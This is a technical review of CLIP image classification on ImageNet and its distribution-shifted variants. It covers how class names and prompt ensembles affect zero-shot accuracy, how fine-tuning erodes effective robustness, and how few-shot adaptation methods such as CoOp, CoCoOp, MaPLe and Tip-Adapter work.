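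This calculation needs the result for every image, which a table of accuracies doesn't provide. Averaging three training runs can't replace it, because averaging reduces the noise from the choice of labelled training photographs but not from the choice of test images, which are the same in all three runs.

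## How much does the zero-shot score depend on class names and prompts?

CLIP builds its classifier from text that researchers choose, so "zero-shot CLIP" can mean several different classifiers, and its score depends on that text as well as on the test images. With the same ViT-B/16 backbone and no training, published scores range from 66.75% to 69.64% on ImageNet and from 74.0% to 77.6% on ImageNet-R, differences at least as large as the gains from many few-shot methods.

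### Choosing a name for each class

ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms into sets. The workers who checked ImageNet's pictures saw a definition of each class, but CLIP gets only the class name. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, point out that these names can be ambiguous. Two classes are called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. "Sorrel" means a colour of horse in ImageNet, but most people use the word for a plant.

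OpenAI wrote its own list of class names for CLIP, in which "sorrel" became "common sorrel horse". *COOkeD* (2025) notes that class 884, "vault", became "vaulted or arched ceiling". *CLIP model is an Efficient Continual Learner* (Thengane, Khan and colleagues, 2022) says that "nail" became "metal nail" because CLIP had associated "nail" with fingernails.

Thengane and colleagues also measured how much the new names help. They ran CLIP with the phrase "a photo of a" before each name. It scored 64.4% on ImageNet with the WordNet names, 66.6% with OpenAI's, and 64.0% with only the first synonym from each WordNet set. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, found a similar effect in SigLIP 2, a much newer model. When the prompt was only the class name, changing the names raised its accuracy from 81.1% to 83.5%.

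Changing a class's name can greatly change accuracy on that class. Kisel and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, and found that using OpenAI's name for the sorrel horse class raised its accuracy from 0% to 98%. Changing "bluetick" to "Bluetick Coonhound" raised accuracy on that dog from 0% to 78%. But each class has only 50 validation images, so the sorrel gain adds only 0.1 points to overall accuracy, and the five largest gains they list add less than 0.4 points in total. If OpenCLIP gains about two points overall, as the other models did, most of that must come from smaller improvements in many classes.

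OpenAI's list also has problems. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) examined 12,605 validation images, a quarter of the set, for which CLIP ranked the right class in its top five but not first. Some of these errors came from the class names. CLIP labelled pictures of screws as "metal nail", possibly because one name has an adjective and the other doesn't, so adding "metal" to distinguish nails from fingernails may have created a new problem. CLIP could also choose "Asian elephant" over the correct class "tusker" because the name "tusker" doesn't contain the word "elephant".

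By trial and error, Kisel and colleagues found more names that work better. Changing "coffeemaker" to "coffeepot" raised accuracy on that class from 48% to 84%. It also raised accuracy on espresso machines from 50% to 72%, even though their name stayed the same, because CLIP assigns each image to the class whose name matches it best. Changing "canoe" to "kayak" raised accuracy from 48% to 100%, because every validation image in that class shows a kayak, although most of the training images show canoes.

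"Common sorrel horse" is a clearer class name, so it should help with any picture of such a horse, even under distribution shift. But "kayak" fits an error in ImageNet's validation set and would probably hurt accuracy on a test set that contains real canoes. All three teams measured renaming only on ImageNet, so it is unclear how much of the two-point gain carries over to ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

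A precise class name doesn't help if the text encoder hasn't learned it. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports that zero-shot CLIP has 3% accuracy on a set of iNaturalist photographs whose classes have scientific names. Replacing each name with descriptive words, chosen using a few images per class, raised accuracy to 7.25%.

### Renaming a text classifier and a learned one

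You can rename a class in zero-shot CLIP by running the new name through the text encoder and replacing one vector, which takes no images or training. In a classifier learned from photographs, the weights for a class come from the pictures in that class, so renaming it doesn't change them. To change what the class covers, you need to add new labelled pictures or combine the scores of existing classes.

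Combining ImageNet class scores can work badly when a dataset's classes don't match ImageNet's. For example, YouTube-BB, a set of video frames, has a "person" class, which ImageNet lacks. The usual workaround is to take the highest score among the ImageNet classes for baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers. Radford and colleagues instead built a CLIP classifier for each dataset from its class names. This raised average effective robustness over seven shifted datasets by 5 points, mostly because of large improvements on a few of them. Accuracy on ObjectNet rose by 2.3 points, even though its classes were meant to overlap closely with ImageNet's. We can infer little from the 5-point gain about ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, because they use ImageNet's own classes.

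Labelled pictures, unlike names alone, show what ImageNet means by a word. A few photographs of sorrel horses would teach a classifier that "sorrel" here is not the plant. Part of a few-shot method's gain over a zero-shot baseline with poor class names may therefore be a correction that better names would have made without labelled pictures.

### Averaging many phrases

The words around the class name also matter. On ImageNet, ViT-B/16 scores about 64.2% with bare class names, 66.9% with the phrase "a photo of", and 68.6% with an ensemble of 80 phrases. A prompt ensemble works as follows:

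1. Write a set of templates, such as "a bad photo of the {}" and "art of the {}".
2. Put the class name into every template, run each phrase through the text encoder, and scale the resulting vectors to length one.
3. Average the vectors for each class.
4. Classify images by cosine similarity to these averages.

For a class name $c_j$, a set of templates $T$ and a text encoder $g$ that returns vectors of length one, the class vector is

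$$w_j = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} g(t(c_j))$$

The averaging happens once, before any images are classified, and still produces a linear classifier with one vector per class, so classifying an image takes no more computation with 80 phrases than with one. Averaging probably helps because each phrase's vector reflects both the object and the wording around it, and the effects of the wording, which differs between phrases, partly cancel out.

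Volkov and colleagues tested a well-known set of seven templates on SigLIP 2. The best single template, "itap of a {}" ("itap" is internet shorthand for "I took a picture"), scored 84.5% on ImageNet, while "a origami {}" scored only 79.9%. Averaging the vectors from all seven scored 85.0%, so templates that do poorly alone can still help. Keeping every phrase's vector separate and choosing the class of the one closest to the image's vector scored only 83.9%.

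The benefit of a prompt ensemble depends on which single prompt you compare it with. On a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, Thengane and colleagues got 75.5% accuracy by averaging 80 prompts and 75.4% with only "a good photo of a".

Feng, Bair and Kolter (2023) say in *Text Descriptions are Compressive and Invariant Representations for Visual Learning* that OpenAI added prompt phrases about art and cartoons to improve accuracy on ImageNet-R, and that accuracy on ImageNet rose as well. The seven-template set also includes prompts for origami and video games, two of the search terms that Hendrycks and colleagues used to collect ImageNet-R.

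### Descriptions written by a language model

A handwritten template has to suit all 1,000 classes, so it can't describe what any one of them looks like. CuPL, short for "customized prompts via language models", gets around this by having GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, write sentences for each class. *What Does a Platypus Look Like* (2023) introduced the method. For each class, CuPL:

1. puts the name into questions such as "What does a {} look like?";
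2. collects GPT-3's answers, for example that a marimba is a large wooden percussion instrument resembling a xylophone;
3. runs the answers through CLIP's text encoder and averages the vectors to get the class vector.

CuPL uses no labelled images. It still depends on the class names, because GPT-3 could describe the wrong kind of crane.

Feng and colleagues describe a related method that asks GPT-3 for features that would help distinguish a class in a photo. CLIP scores the image against a phrase for each feature, and the class's score is the average. This is also a linear classifier. If $f$ is the image vector and $t_1, \dots, t_M$ are the vectors of a class's phrases, then

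$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f^{\top}t_i = f^{\top}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} t_i\right)$$

All these methods therefore change only the classifier's weights. Prompt learning, a few-shot approach, instead uses labelled images to train the vectors around the class name.

### Three baselines for the same backbone

Papers on few-shot CLIP use different zero-shot scores as baselines. Two of the baselines below come from *Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and Kong, 2025), and the third comes from *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the R-Adapter method. All three use CLIP ViT-B/16.

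| Baseline | Probable text | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-V2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, Wang and colleagues | One phrase | 66.75 | 60.91 | 73.99 | 47.53 |
| Zero-shot, Kim and colleagues | 80-phrase ensemble | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.6 | 50.1 |
| CuPL, run by Wang and colleagues | GPT-3 descriptions | 69.64 | 63.37 | 77.07 | 50.68 |

The prompts for the two zero-shot rows are inferred from the scores. The 66.75% is close to the 66.9% that ViT-B/16 gets with "a photo of", and Wang and colleagues give "a photo of dog" as their example prompt. The 68.3% is close to the 68.6% for the 80-phrase ensemble.

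Some of the gap between the two zero-shot rows may not come from prompts. Teams can use different versions of the name list, resize and crop images differently, and compute at different numerical precision. For example, Volkov and colleagues got 77.0% on ImageNet from ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels with seven templates, 0.8 points more than Radford and colleagues. These differences are less likely to affect the comparison between the single phrase and CuPL, because both results come from the same study.

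CuPL beats the single phrase by 2.9 points on ImageNet, 2.5 on ImageNet-V2, 3.1 on ImageNet-R and 3.2 on ImageNet-A. The ensemble's lead over the single phrase varies more, at 1.6, 1.0, 3.6 and 2.6 points respectively. It is largest on ImageNet-R, as expected, since some of the ensemble's phrases mention art, origami and video games. The ensemble beats CuPL by 0.5 points on ImageNet-R but scores 1.3 points lower on ImageNet.

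Better text doesn't seem to make CLIP more robust on ImageNet-V2, though. The straight-line trend from Recht and colleagues predicts 53.9% for the single phrase, 55.6% for the ensemble and 57.1% for CuPL, so effective robustness is +7.0, +6.3 and +6.3 points. The differences are small enough to be sampling error, but there is no sign of an increase.

The choice of baseline can also make a few-shot method look better than it is. Wang and colleagues start their trained classifiers from the average of OpenAI's 80 phrases, but the zero-shot row in their results has the lower score typical of a single phrase. Some of the apparent gain from training therefore probably comes from averaging the phrases.

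### Are tuned prompts still zero-shot?

One objection to all these baselines is that people chose the class names and prompts by checking them against labelled images. Radford and colleagues concede that they repeatedly checked CLIP's accuracy on full validation sets during development, which is unrealistic for a true zero-shot task. CLIP wasn't trained on those labels, but the researchers used them to make decisions. ImageNet's validation set has 50 labelled images per class, about three times as many as a 16-shot method trains on.

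Choosing class names or prompts on the same images used to measure accuracy inflates the score by an amount that depends on how many separate choices people made. Suppose CLIP is about 70% accurate. The 95% margin is 0.4 points over all 50,000 images, so luck can add little when someone picks one set of phrases for every class. The margin for a single class with 50 images is about 13 points, so someone who picks names class by class will sometimes pick one that scored well only by chance.

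In an extreme version of this experiment, Volkov and colleagues used the validation labels to pick the best template for each class, which raised SigLIP 2's accuracy from 85.0% to 90.0%. For the class "polecat", the best template was "a origami polecat", with 84% accuracy against 52% for the next best. ImageNet has no pictures of origami polecats, and only 32% of that class's validation labels are correct, so the template was probably matching the label errors. OpenAI's editing was much milder, but some of the two-point gain from its class names could have a similar cause.

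Tuning the class names and prompts can bias robustness estimates in either direction, depending on which images people tuned them on. Text tuned on ImageNet's validation images should help more on ImageNet than on the shifted sets, which would make zero-shot CLIP look less robust than it is. Phrases added to improve ImageNet-R accuracy make CLIP look more robust on that test than it is.

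## What happened when CLIP was first fitted to ImageNet?

When OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, its robustness had several possible causes. CLIP had trained on 400 million varied images, it had learned from captions instead of class labels, and it had not trained on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues suspected that the last of these mattered, because a classifier that has never trained on ImageNet can't pick up patterns that hold only there. To test this, they fitted CLIP to ImageNet and measured how its accuracy changed on the shifted sets.

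### A linear classifier on all of ImageNet

Radford and colleagues froze the image encoder of ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels and fitted a logistic regression to its features, using all of ImageNet's training images. They kept the weights small with an L2 penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and chose its strength using held-out images.

Fitting CLIP to ImageNet raised its accuracy there by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field roughly three years. Its average accuracy on seven test sets with shifted distributions fell slightly. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-V2, barely changed on two sets of video frames, and fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. Because ImageNet-V2 was made by repeating the procedure used to build ImageNet, Radford and colleagues concluded that fitting mainly helps on data similar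 to ImageNet.

Even the 1.9-point loss on ImageNet-A is too large to be sampling error. The zero-shot classifier got 22.8% of the images wrong and the fitted one 24.7%, so the images that only one of them got right make up at most 47.5% of the 7,500. Even at 47.5%, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be only about 1.6 points.

The loss on ObjectNet is relative to the 70.0% that zero-shot CLIP scores with ImageNet's class names. Radford and colleagues list 72.3% in their detailed results because the classifier there uses ObjectNet's own class names.

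### From 1 to 128 images per class

Radford and colleagues then fitted the same kind of classifier with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 images per class. With 16 images per class, it matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less accurate under distribution shift. The trend among standard models predicts the same shifted accuracy for two models with equal ImageNet accuracy, so the 16-shot classifier's effective robustness was lower than zero-shot CLIP's by exactly the difference in their accuracy on the shifted sets.

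Accuracy on the shifted datasets rose with the number of training images, but by less than the trend among standard ImageNet models predicts from the gain on ImageNet, so effective robustness fell. All the few-shot classifiers were more robust than those models, but most of that advantage was gone when CLIP was fitted to the full training set.

These classifiers did not build on the zero-shot one. The L2 penalty pulled their weights towards zero rather than towards the text vectors. Different starting weights would have made little difference, because this kind of regression has a single best solution and, as Wortsman and colleagues point out, the starting weights don't matter if training reaches it.

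The series therefore compares a classifier made from class names with one made from photographs. It doesn't measure the effect of adding 16 photographs per class to what CLIP already gets from the names. A single photograph doesn't show which of the things in it is the object to be classified, whereas a name identifies it directly. This is probably why CLIP got worse when Radford and colleagues replaced the names with one photograph per class. People sorting pets into 37 breeds improved from 54% to 76% after seeing one example of each, because they could combine it with what they already knew.

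Radford and colleagues tried to combine the two sources by penalising the distance between the learned weights and the text-based ones. When they searched for the best penalty, they often got one so strong that the result was just the zero-shot classifier. Many later few-shot methods keep the text vectors in some form, so they may lose less robustness than this series suggests.

### How robustness changes during training

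Radford and colleagues did not know whether the trade-off was specific to CLIP, and they encouraged the developers of other large pretrained models to check. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) checked Google's Big Transfer models, a family of ResNets, in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*. The largest had been pretrained on JFT, a collection of 300 million labelled images. The team trained a new final layer for ImageNet and measured effective robustness after every pass through the training data.

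As CLIP was fine-tuned on ImageNet, its effective robustness rose and then fell, even though its accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 kept rising. By the end of training, CLIP had no effective robustness left on ImageNet-V2 but kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. The same loss occurs in models that weren't trained on captions. Networks that started from random weights showed no significant effective robustness at any stage.

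Andreassen and colleagues also tested a JFT-trained model on ImageNet without further training, by matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's. This model was about 5 points less accurate than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but had about the same effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

They also compared which images the models got right. All the standard models misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet's validation images, but the smaller ViT-B/32 version of zero-shot CLIP got about 8% of those right. For pairs of models, they measured how often the less accurate model was right when the more accurate one was wrong. This happened unusually often with zero-shot CLIP, and less often once CLIP had a classifier fitted to ImageNet, though still more than among standard models. Fitting had made CLIP's mistakes more like those of other ImageNet classifiers, so it should lose extra accuracy on ImageNet-A because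 of how that set was filtered.

Attempts to keep the robustness failed. Andreassen and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the training kept that accuracy at 63% but did not improve effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1, the counterpart of ImageNet-V2. Training on harder examples helped but lowered final accuracy. Gradually removing the easy examples did not help.

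### Retraining the whole image encoder

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the image encoder along with the classifier, so it changes CLIP's features, whereas fitting only a linear classifier does not. Wortsman and colleagues fully fine-tuned the same backbone, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, for 10 epochs on all of ImageNet. Unlike Radford and colleagues, they started from the classifier made of text vectors. They also fitted their own linear classifier for comparison.

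| Change from zero-shot CLIP (points) | Linear classifier, Radford and colleagues | Linear classifier, Wortsman and colleagues | Full fine-tuning, Wortsman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +9.2 | +8.6 | +9.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | +5.8 | +5.3 | +6.3 |
| ImageNet-R | −4.7 | −3.7 | −9.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −2.8 | −2.2 | −3.0 |
| ObjectNet | −3.8 | −1.9 | −5.8 |
| ImageNet-A | −1.9 | −1.6 | −12.3 |

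Full fine-tuning reached 86.2% on ImageNet, one point more than the linear classifier. But accuracy fell from 89.0% to 79.8% on ImageNet-R and from 77.7% to 65.4% on ImageNet-A. Starting from the text vectors doesn't prevent this loss if training can move the weights far from them.

Full fine-tuning brought CLIP to about the same accuracy as an older kind of model, a ResNeXt pretrained on Instagram pictures and then trained on ImageNet. The ResNeXt scores 86.4% on ImageNet, 80.0% on ImageNet-R and 68.4% on ImageNet-A. Zero-shot CLIP had been about 9 points ahead of it on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

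The smaller ViT-B/16, which most few-shot studies use, lost about as much. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.3% to 81.3%, while ImageNet-R fell from 77.6% to 65.6% and ImageNet-A from 49.8% to 36.7%. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) lists numbers so close to these that they may not come from a new run. It also reports that the zero-shot and fine-tuned models both score 0% on ImageNet pictures with small changes designed to fool the network (an adversarial attack), so CLIP's robustness to natural shifts evidently doesn't extend to such changes.

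Full fine-tuning sometimes does better than a linear classifier under distribution shift. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained models on one style of picture, such as quick drawings or infographics, and tested them on others. Linear classifiers had the lowest robustness, at 61%, and full fine-tuning had the highest, at 73%. The features may need to change more when the training pictures look less like the pretraining pictures.

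### What the learning rate hides

Wortsman and colleagues also found that the size of the loss depends heavily on training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16 for 10 epochs at learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶. The two models differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift.

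ImageNet accuracy gives almost no basis for choosing between these models, and over a wider range of learning rates it favours less robust models. Increasing the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ raised ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but lowered accuracy under shift by 8 points. Choosing by accuracy on the shifted sets would work better, but those sets would then no longer be a fair test.

The full fine-tuning results above come from the higher rate, 3 × 10⁻⁵, so they reflect one fairly aggressive setting. At that rate, ViT-B/16 averaged 53.8% over five shifted sets, compared with 58.1% for zero-shot CLIP. If the 8-point drop is in the same average, the gentlest run must have scored about 62% on the shifted sets, better than zero-shot CLIP, and about 76% on ImageNet. Ordinary fine-tuning can apparently improve accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, provided it stops well short of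 the best ImageNet score.

Andreassen and colleagues, by contrast, found that the learning rate hardly mattered. But they were fine-tuning an ImageNet-trained ResNet on CIFAR-10, and they compared effective robustness at each level of accuracy during training. Wortsman and colleagues compared finished CLIP models, and the learning rate strongly affects how far a model has moved by the end of training.

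### Falling accuracy and falling effective robustness

People often say of all these results that fine-tuning makes CLIP less robust. That can mean that shifted accuracy falls, or only that effective robustness falls while shifted accuracy still rises. If shifted accuracy falls while ImageNet accuracy rises, effective robustness must fall too, because the baseline rises with ImageNet accuracy.

ImageNet-V2 shows the difference most clearly. Andreassen and colleagues published the constants of their trend for it:

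$$\text{logit}(\text{ImageNet-V2 accuracy}) = 0.9225 \times \text{logit}(\text{ImageNet accuracy}) - 0.4896$$

The table compares CLIP and three other models that Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned against this trend. ALIGN and BASIC-L, like CLIP, were trained on image-text pairs, while ViT-H was trained on labelled images from JFT. The effective robustness figures are the author's own calculations.

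| Zero-shot → fitted | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-V2 (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (points) | Average of five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, linear classifier (Radford and colleagues) | 76.2 → 85.4 | 70.1 → 75.9 | +5.9 → +0.1 | 73.3 → 71.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, full fine-tuning | 76.6 → 86.2 | 70.5 → 76.8 | +5.8 → −0.1 | 73.4 → 68.6 |
| ALIGN, full fine-tuning | 76.4 → 88.2 | 70.1 → 80.1 | +5.7 → +0.4 | 74.6 → 75.0 |
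| ViT-H, full fine-tuning | 72.9 → 85.4 | 66.1 → 77.6 | +5.7 → +1.8 | 65.3 → 69.8 |
| BASIC-L, full fine-tuning | 85.6 → 87.5 | 80.5 → 79.8 | +4.5 → +1.1 | 84.1 → 76.3 |

Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 fell in every row, and for CLIP it fell to about zero. Accuracy on ImageNet-V2 rose in every row except BASIC-L's. On ImageNet-R, accuracy and effective robustness both fell for all of these models, with accuracy dropping by between 1.0 and 11.4 points. On ImageNet-A, CLIP and BASIC-L lost accuracy, while ALIGN and ViT-H gained slightly.

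Average accuracy over the five sets fell for CLIP and BASIC-L but rose for ALIGN and ViT-H. Training settings may explain some of that difference, because Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ALIGN and ViT-H at a maximum learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, one sixth of the rate they used for CLIP.

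## How do the few-shot methods change CLIP?

A 16-shot method has only 16,000 ImageNet photographs to learn from, so most few-shot methods freeze CLIP's own weights and train far fewer parameters. Some change the text that goes into the text encoder, some insert trained vectors into both encoders, and others change the output vectors or scores. A few update the encoders' weights.

Nearly all of them train with the same loss, cross-entropy. CLIP gives each labelled photograph $x_i$ a probability for every class, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability for the correct class $y_i$, averaged over the *n* training images:

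$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

A photograph adds 0.11 to the sum if its correct class gets a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if that class gets 0.1. CLIP computes these probabilities from scores, which are cosine similarities divided by a learned temperature of about 0.01, and so multiplied by about 100. A class whose cosine similarity is 0.01 higher than another's therefore scores one point higher, which makes it about 2.7 times as probable.

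### Learning the words around the class name

CLIP's text encoder receives each word, or piece of a word, as a vector of 512 numbers. Zhou and colleagues introduced CoOp (Context Optimization), which replaces the words "a photo of a" with *M* trainable vectors. The input for class *i* is then

$$t_i = [v_1, v_2, \dots, v_M, c_i]$$

where $c_i$ stands for the ordinary word vectors of the class name. The text encoder turns $t_i$ into a class vector, as in zero-shot CLIP. During training, the gradient of the loss passes back through the frozen text encoder and changes only the $v$ vectors. All classes share them, so four vectors amount to 2,048 trained numbers and sixteen to 8,192.

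CoOp's context vectors can start as small random numbers or as the word vectors of "a photo of a". With the second option, training starts exactly at single-phrase zero-shot CLIP. Training can change the class vectors only through the shared context, so CoOp can't adjust "lemon" without also affecting the other 999 classes. The text encoder still computes each class vector from the class name, so you can rename a class after training.

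Zhou and colleagues also tried learning separate context vectors for each class. With sixteen vectors per class and 1,000 classes, this version has 8.2 million trained parameters, and it did worse on ImageNet than the version that shares its vectors across classes.

The trained vectors are hard to interpret. For the vectors trained on ImageNet, the nearest words in CLIP's vocabulary included "potd", "filmed" and "fruit". Vectors that started as "a photo of a" mostly stayed closest to those words, which suggests that they had not moved far.

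### Prompts that depend on the image

CoOp uses the same context for every picture. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* introduced CoCoOp, which adjusts the context to each picture. A small network called the Meta-Net takes the image's feature vector $x$ and outputs a vector $\pi(x)$, which CoCoOp adds to every context vector:

$$v_m(x) = v_m + \pi(x)$$

The Meta-Net's first layer reduces the 512 image features to 32 numbers, and its second expands them back to 512. Together the layers have 32,768 weights. Four context vectors bring the total to 34,816 parameters. Another paper reports 35,360, and the difference of 544 equals the number of bias terms in the two layers.

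CoCoOp trains the context vectors and the Meta-Net jointly, using a cross-entropy loss. The context starts as "a photo of a", and both encoders stay frozen. Because the class vectors vary by image, CoCoOp is no longer a single linear classifier. It is more flexible than CoOp, but all classes still share one context for a given image.

CoCoOp takes much more computation than CoOp because it runs the text encoder once per class for every picture, while CoOp runs it once per class for the whole batch. With 1,000 classes, the CoCoOp team could only train on one picture at a time.

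CoCoOp's extra parameters alone do not explain its higher accuracy than CoOp on unseen classes. The team trained both methods on half of ImageNet's classes and tested them on the other half. CoCoOp scored 70.4% on the unseen classes, while CoOp with four vectors scored 67.9%. Enlarging CoOp to 60 vectors, or 30,720 parameters, lowered its score to 65.3%.

### Linked prompts in both encoders

CoOp and CoCoOp leave the image's feature vector unchanged. *MaPLe* (2022) introduced a method that changes it by inserting trained vectors into both encoders. It works as follows:

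1. On the text side, two trainable vectors join the word vectors at the input.
2. A trained linear map converts these two vectors, which have 512 entries each, into two vectors with 768 entries, the width of the image encoder.
3. The converted vectors join the vectors for the image's patches.
4. At each of the next few layers, new trained vectors replace the old ones on both sides, again linked by a linear map.

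Because of the link, errors on the image side also change the text vectors. In tests on 11 datasets, average accuracy on classes left out of training was 75.1% with the link and 74.1% when the two sides were trained separately.

Almost all the trained parameters are in the linear maps. Each layer needs about 395,000 parameters, so the usual nine-layer version has 3.55 million. The 1,000-class ImageNet runs used only three layers, or about 1.2 million parameters.

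MaPLe also trains with cross-entropy. It doesn't start exactly at zero-shot CLIP, because only the text vectors in the first layer start from the words "a photo of a". The deeper text vectors start at random, and the image encoder receives extra vectors it never had in pretraining. MaPLe can change both the image features and the class vectors, but all the changes pass through CLIP's frozen layers.

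### Training the text classifier directly

Since zero-shot CLIP is a linear classifier, a simpler approach is to train its class vectors. For ViT-B/16 and ImageNet, there are 1,000 vectors of 512 numbers each, or 512,000 numbers in total. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues, 2023) gives a recipe that starts from the text vectors, trains with cross-entropy, keeps CLIP's temperature, and rescales each class vector to length one after every step. The recipe also trains on 20 randomly cropped, zoomed or flipped versions of each photograph.

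Unlike the regression that Radford and colleagues fitted, this recipe has no L2 penalty and stops after a fixed number of steps, so the result depends heavily on the starting point. With one image per class, average accuracy over 11 datasets was 61.3% with the full recipe, 48.7% without the rescaling, and 30.4% with a random start.

This is partly because each gradient step changes a class vector by adding or subtracting multiples of the training images' feature vectors. If there are fewer training images than features, part of every text vector can't change, except by rescaling. 16-shot ImageNet has 16,000 images and 512 features, so every part of the text vectors can change.

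Training can then turn the text vectors into any linear classifier on CLIP's features, and only the learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the vectors move. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues found that test accuracy on ImageNet peaked before training converged. They also propose CLAP, which penalises movement away from the original text vectors.

*Task Residual for Tuning Vision-Language Models* (2022) introduced TaskRes, which keeps each text vector $t_j$ frozen and adds a trained correction $r_j$:

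$$w_j = t_j + \alpha r_j$$

The corrections start at zero, so TaskRes starts as zero-shot CLIP. It has the same number of trained parameters as the linear classifier (512,000), and Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues argue that it is the same method with a rescaled learning rate. Under plain gradient descent, the gradient for $r_j$ is α times the gradient for $w_j$, and any change in $r_j$ is multiplied by α again when it is applied to $w_j$. Each update to $w_j$ is therefore scaled by α², so setting α = 0.5 has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by four.

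Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks the trained numbers towards zero, breaks this equivalence. It pulls the classifier back to the text vectors when $r_j$ is trained, but away from them when $w_j$ is trained.

### Adjusting the image features

*CLIP-Adapter* (2021) introduced a method that leaves the class vectors alone and adjusts the image's feature vector after it comes out of the encoder. A small two-layer network *g* computes a correction, and the method blends it with the original features. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues write this as

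$$f' = f + \alpha\, g(f)$$

The network has a narrow middle layer to limit overfitting. If that layer has 128 units, a quarter of the 512 features, the network has about 131,000 weights, which start at random values and are trained with cross-entropy. Setting α to zero gives zero-shot CLIP, and a small α keeps the features close to the originals unless the network's output grows large. The same method works on text features, but adapting the image features performed best.

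All classes share the correction, so it can't adjust one class's vector separately, as a trained linear classifier can. But it is a nonlinear function of the features, so it can treat two kinds of picture differently.

### Tip-Adapter's cache of photographs

*Tip-Adapter* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the labelled photographs without any training. It stores the feature vector of every training photograph along with its label, then compares a new image with all the stored ones. Each stored photograph adds to the score of its own class, and photographs more similar to the new image add more.

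Let $f$ be the new image's feature vector, and let the columns of $W$ be the text vectors. The columns of $F$ are the stored feature vectors, and each row of $L$ has a 1 for one photograph's class and 0 elsewhere. All feature vectors have length one. The class scores are

$$s = 100\, f^{\top}W + \alpha \exp\left(-\beta\,(1 - f^{\top}F)\right) L$$

The first term is the zero-shot score and the second comes from the cache. Zhang and colleagues leave the factor of 100 out of their formula, but Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues point out that it applies only to the zero-shot term. Without it, even a few photographs would easily outweigh the text.

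This example has two classes, lemon and orange, with two stored photographs of each. It uses α = 1 and β = 5.5, the best values that Zhang and colleagues tried on ImageNet. The similarities are invented.

| | Lemon | Orange |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the class's text vector | 0.250 | 0.255 |
| Zero-shot score | 25.00 | 25.50 |
| Similarity to the two stored photographs | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.5 |
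| Weights, exp(−5.5 × (1 − similarity)) | 0.577 and 0.333 | 0.111 and 0.064 |
| Cache score | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Total score | 25.91 | 25.67 |

Zero-shot CLIP picks orange, with a probability of 62%. The cache changes the answer to lemon, with a probability of 56%. If the text similarity for orange had been 0.260, its total would have been 26.17 and the answer would have stayed orange. Doubling α would then have changed the answer to lemon.

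The setting β controls how quickly a photograph's weight falls as it becomes less similar. With a high β, only the closest photographs count.

The weight of one photograph can't exceed 1, so with 16 shots and α = 1 the cache can add at most 16 points to a class. In practice it adds far less, because no photograph is a perfect match. Relying too much on the photographs can make CLIP less accurate than ignoring the cache, as happened with α = 4 in 16-shot tests on ImageNet with a ResNet-50.

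Tip-Adapter-F is a trained version of Tip-Adapter. It starts from the stored feature vectors and adjusts them with a cross-entropy loss, while the labels and both encoders stay fixed. For ViT-B/16 and 16-shot ImageNet, this means training 16,000 vectors of 512 numbers each, or 8.2 million numbers in total. After training, the vectors are no longer the features of real photographs. If their length exceeds one, the 16-point limit no longer applies.

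Methods that work on the encoders' output are quick to train, because the text vectors stay fixed or need computing only once. With a ResNet-50 and on the same GPU, Zhang and colleagues trained Tip-Adapter-F on 16-shot ImageNet in five minutes, compared with nearly 15 hours for CoOp.

### Updating the encoders' own weights

For ViT-B/16, full fine-tuning trains the classifier and about 86 million weights in the image encoder, usually with cross-entropy. The classifier can start from the text encoder's vectors, but training then changes it, and nothing in the method keeps the model close to zero-shot CLIP.

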